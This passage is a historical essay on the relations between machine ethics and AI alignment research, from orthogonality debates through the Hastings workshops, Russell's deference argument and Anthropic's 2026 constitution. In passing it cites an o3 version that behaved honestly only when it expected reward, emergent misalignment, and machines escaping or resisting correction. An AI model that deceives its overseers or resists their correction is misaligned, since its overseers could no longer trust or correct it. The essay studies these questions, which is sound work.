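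Cannon also posted the paper on LessWrong. In the discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one commenter tried to show what caring only about Go would be like. The commenter asked readers to imagine being in a simulation populated by unconscious characters, while everyone real is held in a secret prison. If white wins a certain game of Go, the prisoners all go free, but if black wins, they suffer forever. You would bribe, rob and do anything to stay switched on, and you would have no patience for talk of honourable play. The example makes single-mindedness easy to imagine by giving the reader a strong moral reason to win, but it doesn't show that a general intelligence could be single-minded about Go itself.

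Another commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematically defined agent whose goal never changes, and it would be superintelligent if anyone had enough computing power to run it. But someone pointed out in reply that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goal, so it is no evidence of what would happen to a machine that could.

Both sides conceded some points. Müller and Cannon accepted that the argument for catastrophe may need only the premise that a superintelligence *might* escape control, not that it would. They had never denied that AI could do great damage, and they wrote that they "could well be wrong somewhere". One of their critics thought that reflection would probably eliminate many goals, leaving a smaller number of stable ones. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, for instance, might both become much more intelligent without changing sides.

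Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, developed a similar idea, in which a machine's goal is pictured as a point that moves as the machine reflects. If orthogonality is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every intelligent agent must discover and obey, it can come to rest in only one place. There might also be several resting places, some much better for us than others, and alignment researchers would then have to start the machine close to a good one. Asking where a machine's goal could come to rest seems more useful than arguing about whether intelligence and goals are completely independent.

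Joe Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, offered another reason for optimism. He argued that a fully general intelligence would need a body, and that having one would lead it to share our moral foundations, including coordination with others and respect for shared resources. Language models pose a problem for this argument because they have become competent at a very wide range of tasks without bodies, though Cruz could reply that they aren't yet fully general.

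*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models also pose a problem for the orthogonality thesis. People write about what is true and what is acceptable in the same texts, so a model that learns from those texts picks up knowledge and values together. This describes well where such models start, but the emergent misalignment that can follow training on insecure code suggests that a model's values may later change separately from its knowledge.

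The AI risk community has mostly kept to the modest form of the orthogonality thesis that Tarsney gives, that intelligence guarantees no particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that this form gives little information about which goals are likely, and some people close to the community agree.

### Who had read what, and who spoke for whom

Keiper and Schulman found it "frankly astonishing" that most Friendly AI theorists seemed ignorant of more than two thousand years of ethics. The charge fits *Creating Friendly AI* fairly well, whose reference list is full of science fiction and nanotechnology. It was less fair by 2011. Bostrom was a philosopher, Chalmers had already connected the singularity to Kant and Hume, and Muehlhauser and Helm would soon test a series of moral theories against the Golem Genie thought experiment.

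This neglect extended beyond people who worried about superintelligence. In Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines*, Allen and Wallach discuss Delphi, a program that gave moral verdicts on situations that people typed in. It classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed your children as wrong, but users could get it to approve of genocide if this saved enough lives. Its makers had trained it on human judgments and rejected explicit moral theories, on the grounds that philosophers had worked on them for centuries without making progress. They had not considered combining the two methods, which Allen had recommended in 2000. When Wallach asked some of the better-known people in the field, he found that nobody had consulted them.

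Allen thought philosophers were partly to blame. He said they qualify everything and like strange cases that help them compare theories, so an engineer who asks which theory to use may not get an answer. Wallach and Vallor went further. In a Carnegie Council podcast (2022), Wallach said they had both expressed concern that ethical philosophy was inadequate for the problems AI raises. If they were right, reading more philosophy would have saved the AI risk community from some old mistakes but would not have given it a solution.

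The charge that a small group presumed to speak for humanity is harder to answer by reading their work. Yudkowsky took it seriously when he designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but programmers would still have to decide how to combine people's wishes. Machine ethicists had no better answer, since the Andersons' programs relied on an ethicist's judgments. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that a central question for alignment is how to choose fair principles for people who disagree.

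The sociologist Ross Graham provides some evidence about how much the people in this debate agreed. He searched an engineering database and a philosophy database for academic work on the ethics of artificial general intelligence. He found 81 articles and books, 38 from engineering, 39 from philosophy and 4 from both. He read them all and classified their arguments.

Both groups regarded existential risk as the central issue, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. The technical writers gave experts a larger role, and one argued that scientists' high intelligence equips them to justify ethical decisions to the public. The philosophical writers preferred more democratic control and doubted that anyone could yet be an expert on machines that didn't exist. The technical writers were also more hopeful that a superintelligence could discover moral facts.

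Graham's results are evidence against the idea that everyone who worried about superintelligence was a utilitarian. He had expected the technical writers to judge actions mainly by their consequences, but they were more sympathetic to moral rules than the philosophers were, and both groups criticised utilitarianism at length. One article calls it obviously wrong to press a button that has an even chance of breaking a random person's leg or healing somebody's broken one, even though the expected harm is zero. This doesn't answer Wallach and Vallor's complaint, which was about the alignment researchers' vocabulary, not their choice of moral theory.

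The study is weaker evidence that the AI risk community was like-minded. A search for "superintelligence" and "ethics" will mostly find work by people who think superintelligence matters, so their agreement about the importance of existential risk isn't surprising. Graham also sorted works by database rather than by their authors' training, so he quotes Wallach as a technical writer and sometimes quotes Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, as a philosophical one. And he left out blogs and forums, where SIAI's circle did much of its writing.

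Wallach addressed where these writers lived, which neither the study nor Keiper and Schulman's essay discusses. At a public discussion published by the Carnegie Council, he said he no longer wanted to sit on panels without people from other regions, particularly Asia and the Arab world, because Americans and Europeans had dominated the whole subject. He was talking about moral decision-making by machines, so his complaint applied to his own field as well.

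## Contacts and attempted bridges, 2000 to 2020

Wallach entered machine ethics through a working group on technology and ethics that Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had set up at Yale. He went to its first meeting. Bostrom left after about a year, and Wallach took over as chair a year later, after Kaplan had an accident. Wallach described these events in the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). His acquaintance with Bostrom doesn't seem to have led to any joint work, nor did most contacts between the two communities over the next fifteen years.

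### Contacts before 2015

The Andersons trace the expression "machine ethics" to J. Storrs Hall, who was writing about superintelligence from the start. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) rejected the precaution of programming machines to treat humans as a special case, because machines cleverer than us would find the loopholes, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram themselves. He thought they would probably also want to build smarter robots of their own. Muehlhauser and Helm made much the same objection to rules in 2012.

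Hall wanted to give machines a universal ethics that would be as valuable to them as to us. He compared a moral code to a grammar, which children absorb without studying it. He thought codes survive when they make people act against their immediate interests in ways that help their society prosper. For example, each farmer on a common pasture gains by adding another cow, but they all lose once the grass is gone. A village with a taboo on extra cows will do better than its neighbours, even if nobody remembers the reason for the taboo.

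Hall was hopeful partly because he thought people had already built a huge machine of this kind in government, where rules determine what happens regardless of what individual officials prefer. He observed that liberal democracies, which ran most like machines, had murdered far fewer people in the twentieth century than governments controlled by one man. But voters and courts can change a government's rules, while people might be unable to change the machines Hall was writing about. His evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because a code that helps rough equals prosper together gives a superintelligence no obvious reason to protect people who have nothing to offer it.

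In December 2006 Hall gave a lecture, also titled *Ethics for Machines*, at a Florida colloquium on the law of future kinds of persons. He argued that so-called artificial intelligence was really artificial skill supplied by human programmers, so the programmer was still the responsible agent. Wallach attended at least one of Hall's talks. In the Foresight Institute's *Machine Ethics / Moral Machines postscript*, Hall links to a recording of the talk and says Wallach asks a question about 27 minutes in.

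Wallach spoke at the Florida colloquium in December 2008. The organisers had asked him to read from *Moral Machines*, and he chose the last chapter. It begins with the singularity and how to keep machines friendly to us if they match or exceed human intelligence. Wallach summarised that part in a sentence and read from the parts on legal responsibility, rights and regulation, which he expected to interest this audience more. He asked whether it makes sense to punish a robot that feels no pain and doesn't value its freedom. He also suggested that marriage might be among the first rights legislatures considered for robots, because some humans would want it too.

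A machine ethicist read to an audience of futurists from his chapter on the far future, but said hardly anything about controlling a superintelligence. Wallach and Allen had called even questions of robot liability and rights "futuristic compared to the aims of this book". The chapter did not satisfy critics from the AI risk side, who complained that the book had neglected Friendly AI.

The 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, which James Moor edited with Amnon Eden, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, came closer to a direct exchange by including commentaries by other writers after many of the chapters. The online contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, includes replies by the economist Robin Hanson to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, and by William Rapaport to a chapter on the threat from reward-driven AI systems.

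Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who had worked together on ethically correct robots, also contributed to the book. But their chapter, written with Alexander Bringsjord, was "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that the belief rests on faith. Eden and colleagues put it in a part on scepticism, along with the interim report of a 2008–09 AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. Elsewhere in the book, Muehlhauser and Helm took the possibility of a superintelligence seriously and asked what values to give it. People who doubted that such a machine would exist had little reason to join that discussion.

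### The Puerto Rico meeting and its agenda

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico, mainly to discuss the safety of artificial general intelligence. Less than six years earlier, the AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. According to Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired that panel, told the Puerto Rico meeting that most AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence. Selman attributed the change to recent breakthroughs in computer perception and learning.

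Wallach remembers himself and Moor as the only two people there who had been active in machine ethics. He called the two of them "backbenchers". They heard the term "value alignment" there for the first time, and Wallach realised that most of the AI researchers who used it had little or no idea that machine ethics existed, although *Moral Machines* had been in print for about six years. He concluded that the organisers either knew little about machine ethics and neighbouring fields, such as the study of how complex systems fail and recover, or did not consider them a high priority.

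FLI did include machine ethics in its research agendas. The shorter one, *Research Priorities*, listed it under law and ethics. The longer one, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, separates short-term from long-term priorities and puts machine ethics among the short-term ones. It repeats the shorter agenda's question about self-driving cars. Its only other questions on the subject are how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should discuss such choices with the public, and whether there should be national standards. None of these questions is about how to program a machine to make moral decisions.

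The survey's long-term priorities include a separate heading, "Ethics", under validity, the group of problems about making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. A philosopher who wanted to work on the values of a superintelligence would therefore have found that topic and machine ethics in different parts of the survey. The acknowledgements name about 35 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but none of the founders of machine ethics.

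The two literatures had been making some of the same points without much contact. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen borrowed an example from Peter Norvig of Google, who asked whether manufacturers would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits if robots drove half of America's cars and annual deaths fell from about 42,000 to 31,000. The FLI survey has almost the same example, in which carmakers who halve 40,000 deaths receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

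FLI funded a few machine ethics projects under the shared agenda, but by 2018 its grants were only for work on artificial general intelligence.

In Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Wallach called it "a two-edged sword" that people who worked on near-term problems were suddenly getting attention, largely because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had raised fears about superintelligence. He doubted that superintelligence was achievable. But he praised the engineers who wanted to start on the control problem before anyone knew whether it was achievable, partly because their work would also apply to nearer problems.

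FLI held its second large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where Wallach argued for more contact between fields. In *Silo-Busting* (Wallach, 2017), he listed about twenty fields that could help with beneficial AI, including machine ethics, forensics and social robotics. He also listed the obstacles, including misunderstandings over terms and a division between people worried about the near term and those worried about existential risk.

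The Asilomar meeting produced 23 principles for AI development, which California's legislature endorsed in a 2018 resolution. One of them, value alignment, states that designers should be able to assure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values throughout their operation. It doesn't specify whose values count or what a machine should do when those values conflict.

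### The Hastings Center workshops

Wallach made the most serious attempt to bring the two communities together. After the Puerto Rico conference, he applied to FLI for money to hold three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that had spent decades getting people with conflicting beliefs to work together on practical problems. His co-chairs were Stuart Russell, Selman and the legal scholar Gary Marchant. The first workshop took place in April 2016 and the second that autumn, and Wallach scheduled the last for April 2018. Each had 20 to 25 participants and lasted two days.

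The list of participants includes Colin Allen, Arkin, Bringsjord and Hall from machine ethics, and Soares and Andrew Critch from alignment research. It also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The Andersons, Moor, Bostrom and Yudkowsky aren't on it.

Russell asked the workshop participants whether they wouldn't want work on the safety of superintelligence to begin now if there were even a ten per cent chance of it arriving in the next fifty years. They all agreed fairly easily that they should not dismiss the possibility. They did not agree on how much money it deserved, or on whether making today's machines safer would help with a superintelligence at all.

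The AI researchers and the ethicists also disagreed about each other's methods. According to Wallach, the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted they had much to offer and thought they made everything too complicated. The ethicists thought the AI researchers' proposals were naïve. The philosopher Shannon Vallor described this dispute in an essay for Wallach's final report, to which Russell also contributed an essay.

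Vallor used the example of a robot barista that learns to serve coffee faster and discovers that the fastest method is to throw it in customers' faces. Alignment researchers and machine ethicists would both call this a failure, but they would fix it differently. Alignment researchers would want the robot to learn what customers prefer, mainly by watching how people behave. A robot that learned this reliably could serve coffee properly even if its own reasoning were completely amoral. Machine ethicists wanted the robot to have some moral intelligence of its own, and many thought nothing else would make it reliably safe.

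Vallor doubted that watching people would be enough to teach a machine morality. People don't always do, or even want to do, what they ought to, so somebody would have to choose carefully whom the machine watched. The right balance between values also changes with the situation. We make adults wear seat belts for their own safety, but we don't lock them in padded rooms. No fixed rule determines where to draw the line, yet people can explain why they draw it where they do. A machine that had learned only the pattern of moral behaviour could not give those reasons, negotiate with somebody who disagreed or learn properly from a moral mistake.

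She was just as critical of the rules that many machine ethicists had programmed. A machine with an absolute rule against lying would answer a death squad's questions truthfully. Programmers who gave it several rules would need another to rank them, and no universal ranking seems to work. She preferred a hybrid, perhaps one that starts with simple rules and good examples, as children do, and gradually develops judgment.

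Vallor then gave the alignment researchers' reply that a machine doesn't need moral intelligence if it can learn people's values by observation. On their view, moral intelligence may also be dangerous, because a machine that can think about ethics for itself can change its moral views and move away from our morality and interests. This disagreement was deeper than the one about methods. Machine ethicists wanted a machine that could recognise and refuse a wicked order, but alignment researchers saw that ability as a way for people to lose control.

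Russell didn't accept that a machine's reasons matter in themselves. In his example, Alice and Bob each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two children. Alice gives by reflex, but Bob feels for Connie and considers whether the local shelter could make better use of the money. We may think better of Bob, but Russell saw no moral difference between the two if they were machines without any experiences and the consequences were the same.

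The argument is sound if the consequences are always the same. In practice, people see only some of what a machine does, and its reasons affect what it will do in situations they haven't seen. For example, an engineer who had seen the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied only when it expected a reward for honesty would have wrongly concluded that it reliably kept promises. Vallor's interest in reasons is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about consequences.

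### Uncertainty and deference

Russell's own proposal was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it is initially uncertain about. Suppose a digital assistant is deciding whether to buy its owner a plane ticket. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she wants the ticket, in which case buying it is worth 10 points to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case buying it is worth −20. Buying the ticket without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the assistant asks first, it buys the ticket only if she wants it, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average.

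More generally, let *U* be the unknown value of an action to the person, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Then

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the average result if the person decides, and the right side is the best the machine can do by deciding alone. The same inequality gives the machine a reason to let her switch it off, since she would presumably do that only if its plan were bad for her. So a designer might get a machine that accepts correction without writing a rule that requires it. But the reason disappears if the machine becomes certain of what she wants. It also weakens if she often misjudges her own interests, because the left side is calculated on the assumption that she chooses correctly.

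Russell thought the workshops had helped connect this theory with older work on welfare and morality. A machine that serves many people has to combine their preferences, which moral philosophers and economists had been trying to do for decades. It has to decide, for example, whether to give more to somebody who gets enormous pleasure from every resource, and whether to count preferences that come from envy or malice. In Kahneman's research, the self that has an experience and the self that remembers it can disagree about whether it was worth having, and Russell asked which one the machine should serve.

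Russell's group added a new puzzle with a result by Critch, Nishant Desai and Russell. Suppose two people with equal claims on a machine disagree about the weather. Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent and Ben puts it at 40 per cent. If they want an agreement that neither could improve, in their own view, without making it worse for the other, the machine should adjust the weight it gives each person's preferences according to how well that person predicted. If it rains, Ann's preferences should count twice as much as Ben's (0.8 against 0.4). Both would accept this beforehand, because each expects to be right. Over many years, though, people who predict badly would lose most of their influence, and Russell found the implications for moral philosophy unsettling.

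This was the kind of work Wallach had hoped for, because it put a question from moral philosophy into a form engineers could use. It drew more on economics than on anything the machine ethicists involved had built.

### What the workshops produced

The second workshop covered value alignment and machine ethics in the most depth. At the third, participants discussed a possible joint project, a personal assistant that could pay for things, screen calls and manage its owner's finances. Both groups would have had work to do on it, because the assistant would have to learn what its owner wanted and avoid pestering or cheating other people. Wallach's final report describes the project only as a possibility.

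According to the summary of Wallach's proposal that the Future of Life Institute published, the project would produce a special report and a dedicated issue of a scholarly journal. The report exists, but the list of results in its conclusion doesn't mention a journal issue and mostly describes what participants went on to do. For example, a discussion of children and AI at the third workshop helped inspire a joint initiative by UNICEF and the World Economic Forum.

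In his report, Wallach credited the workshops with a "seminal role" in creating a worldwide community for AI safety and ethics, a claim The Hastings Center repeated in its news. He also admitted in the report that their influence was impossible to measure. So many AI conferences appeared between 2015 and 2018 that researchers from different fields might have met anyway. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that some leading people in both communities now knew who the others were and what they worked on.

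The project's recommendations were mostly about governance and included an international congress due to meet by November 2019. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records the closing event, where Wallach sat on a panel with Russell, Selman, Francesca Rossi and David Roscoe of the Hastings Center. By November 2019, Wallach was inviting podcast listeners to a congress in Prague the following April. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked for examples of working machine ethics, Wallach answered, "There really isn't much," and he thought the same was true of value alignment.

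Wallach thought the fields were converging. Alignment researchers had begun by assuming very intelligent machines, but once they tried to build something, they had to experiment on the limited systems that existed. He regarded these experiments as, in effect, machine ethics. He said he didn't care about either name as long as people learned from one another, and he had seen arrogance on both sides.

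Rossi's conference, *AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES), lasted longer than the workshops. She had attended all three workshops, and she proposed AIES and helped to organise it because she wanted researchers from several disciplines to have a place for refereed papers. The AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery sponsored it. The first meeting took place in New Orleans in 2018 alongside the AAAI's annual conference, with 62 papers, two panels and four invited talks. It covered law, economics and philosophy as well as AI research, so machine ethicists and alignment researchers could both submit work there without presenting it as another kind of research.

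One of the 2018 papers shows how such a venue could connect the two fields. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield had worked on robots that predict how their actions will affect people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they reported three experiments showing that small changes could make an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. A robot that can predict what would harm someone can use that prediction to prevent the harm or to cause it. The paper was about machine ethics, but it raised a familiar alignment concern, that the same abilities can serve good or bad goals.

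Rossi had given the two communities a place to meet at AIES, but the conference, which still runs, mostly attracted people working on AI ethics in the wider sense, such as fairness and accountability. Later counts of papers suggest that few people at such conferences discuss AI safety in any depth.

### Three arguments for a connection

Other writers tried to connect the fields by argument. *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (Boyles, 2018) proposed artificial moral agents as a protection against a bad singularity. Boyles reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence would have most or all human mental abilities. Since moral reasoning is one of them, he concluded that such a machine should also be an artificial moral agent.

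Boyles combined a distinction from the AI risk literature with one from machine ethics. David Chalmers had divided the routes to human-level AI into those that extend or copy human brains and those that start from something else. Minds built the first way would probably begin with human values, though they might lose them as they became more intelligent. For machines built the second way, Boyles turned to Wallach and Allen's top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. He then compared three accounts of artificial moral agency, by Moor, John Sullins, and Wallach and Allen. He found no agreement about which was most likely to work and left that question to philosophers.

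The argument does not account for Yampolskiy and Fox's distinction between predicting moral judgments and being motivated to act on them. Boyles's analogy for the danger also makes his own proposal look less safe. He asked whether anybody could make a pig fully understand why people consider it acceptable to slaughter pigs. If a superintelligence's values might be equally far beyond us, its superb moral reasoning might lead it to a conclusion that we could not understand and that would kill us.

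Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller were more cautious in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019). All four had links to a Cambridge centre where philosophers and computer scientists study the future of intelligence together. They distinguished machines that behave in line with ethical standards from machines that can reason about ethics, both of which people often call "ethical machines". A lift that stops when somebody's arm is in the door behaves well without any ethical reasoning. Alignment researchers want something close to the first kind of machine, while many machine ethicists wanted the second.

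"Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics" (2019), by Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller, argued that there were good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, including the hope that it would improve people's moral thinking as well as machines' behaviour. It also set out four risks. The machines might fail or become corrupted, as Vanderelst and Winfield's robots had. They might spread one set of values at the expense of others. Engineers might create machines whose own interests matter morally, which would give people new duties. And people who leave moral decisions to machines might become worse at making them.

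The AI risk community had usually argued that machine ethics would fail for a superintelligence. Most of the risks that Cave and colleagues described could arise with ordinary machines, including machines that work well. If a hospital's software always gave a defensible answer about who should get the last bed, doctors might stop thinking about the question themselves. The paper therefore gave machine ethicists a list of safety problems they could study without believing in an intelligence explosion. It also gave alignment researchers a reason to ask whether a well-behaved machine needs moral reasoning.

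In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what a machine should align with. He distinguished a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, which can all differ. For example, a man who asks his digital assistant to order cigarettes has given a clear instruction, and his past purchases reveal a strong preference. But smoking is against his interests, and he may have said last week that he wanted to quit.

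Gabriel favoured values, but he didn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if somebody found it, many people would reasonably disagree, and using machines to impose it on them would be a form of domination. He wanted principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and he considered three ways of finding them. The first was to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, perhaps human rights. The second, from John Rawls, was to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. The third was to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

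"Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) made moral disagreement, the problem that had limited machine ethics, its main question. Susan Leigh Anderson had advised against letting machines act on their own where experts disagree, but people around the world with very different beliefs would soon be using the same AI systems, and companies weren't going to wait for agreement. Iason Gabriel published the paper in *Minds and Machines*, one of the few journals that both communities had used, and he worked at DeepMind, which could try his ideas.

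In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and others published experiments in which people played a game about harvesting wood in groups of four, where some players had better land than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should increase the group's total harvest or help whoever was worst off. People who didn't yet know which land they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst off. The experiments show that ordinary people can use the veil of ignorance, which philosophers had mostly treated as a thought experiment. But they don't address how to get a machine to follow the principle once people have chosen it, which was the problem that worried Stuart Russell and Nate Soares.

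### The same questions after 2020

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Russell as its president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It gives people who work on catastrophic risks and people who work on present harms a regular place to meet, which is much of what Wallach wanted from the Hastings workshops that Russell had co-chaired. But the "ethical" in its name refers to AI ethics in general, of which machine ethics is only a small part.

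In the 2019 podcast, Perry suggested to Wallach that machine ethics might be unnecessary, because a machine that learned what people value from books, films and conversations would also pick up their moral theories. Wallach objected that nobody had such a machine, and that engineers would first have to solve lower-level problems, such as getting a machine to understand what a norm is. Perry's guess about how machines would learn was the better one, since language models learned about norms from huge amounts of text, without a separate program to teach them.

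Developers still had to decide which of the values in that text a model should act on, so some companies wrote down the ones they chose. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described *constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the researchers train it on the revised answers. A model also uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgments supply the reward for further training.

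In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, with substantial contributions from another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith. It includes a few absolute prohibitions but relies on Claude's good character and judgment for most decisions. This approach is close to the hybrid that Wallach and Allen recommended in 2009, and even closer to Vallor's version, in which a machine starts with simple rules and examples and develops something like practical wisdom.

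Askell and Carlsmith probably did not take their design directly from machine ethics, since neither had made a career in that field. Askell wrote her doctorate on ethics in worlds with infinitely many people, and Carlsmith was known for a report on the existential risk from AI systems that seek power. They seem to have arrived at the older design because they faced the same problem as earlier researchers, which is that rules are too rigid and examples alone leave too much to chance.

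In the constitution, Anthropic also takes a side in the dispute Vallor reported from the Hastings workshops. As a machine ethicist would, the company wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse seriously unethical requests. But for now it asks Claude to give higher priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even where Claude's own ethical reasoning would lead it to do otherwise. The company explains that training might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing.
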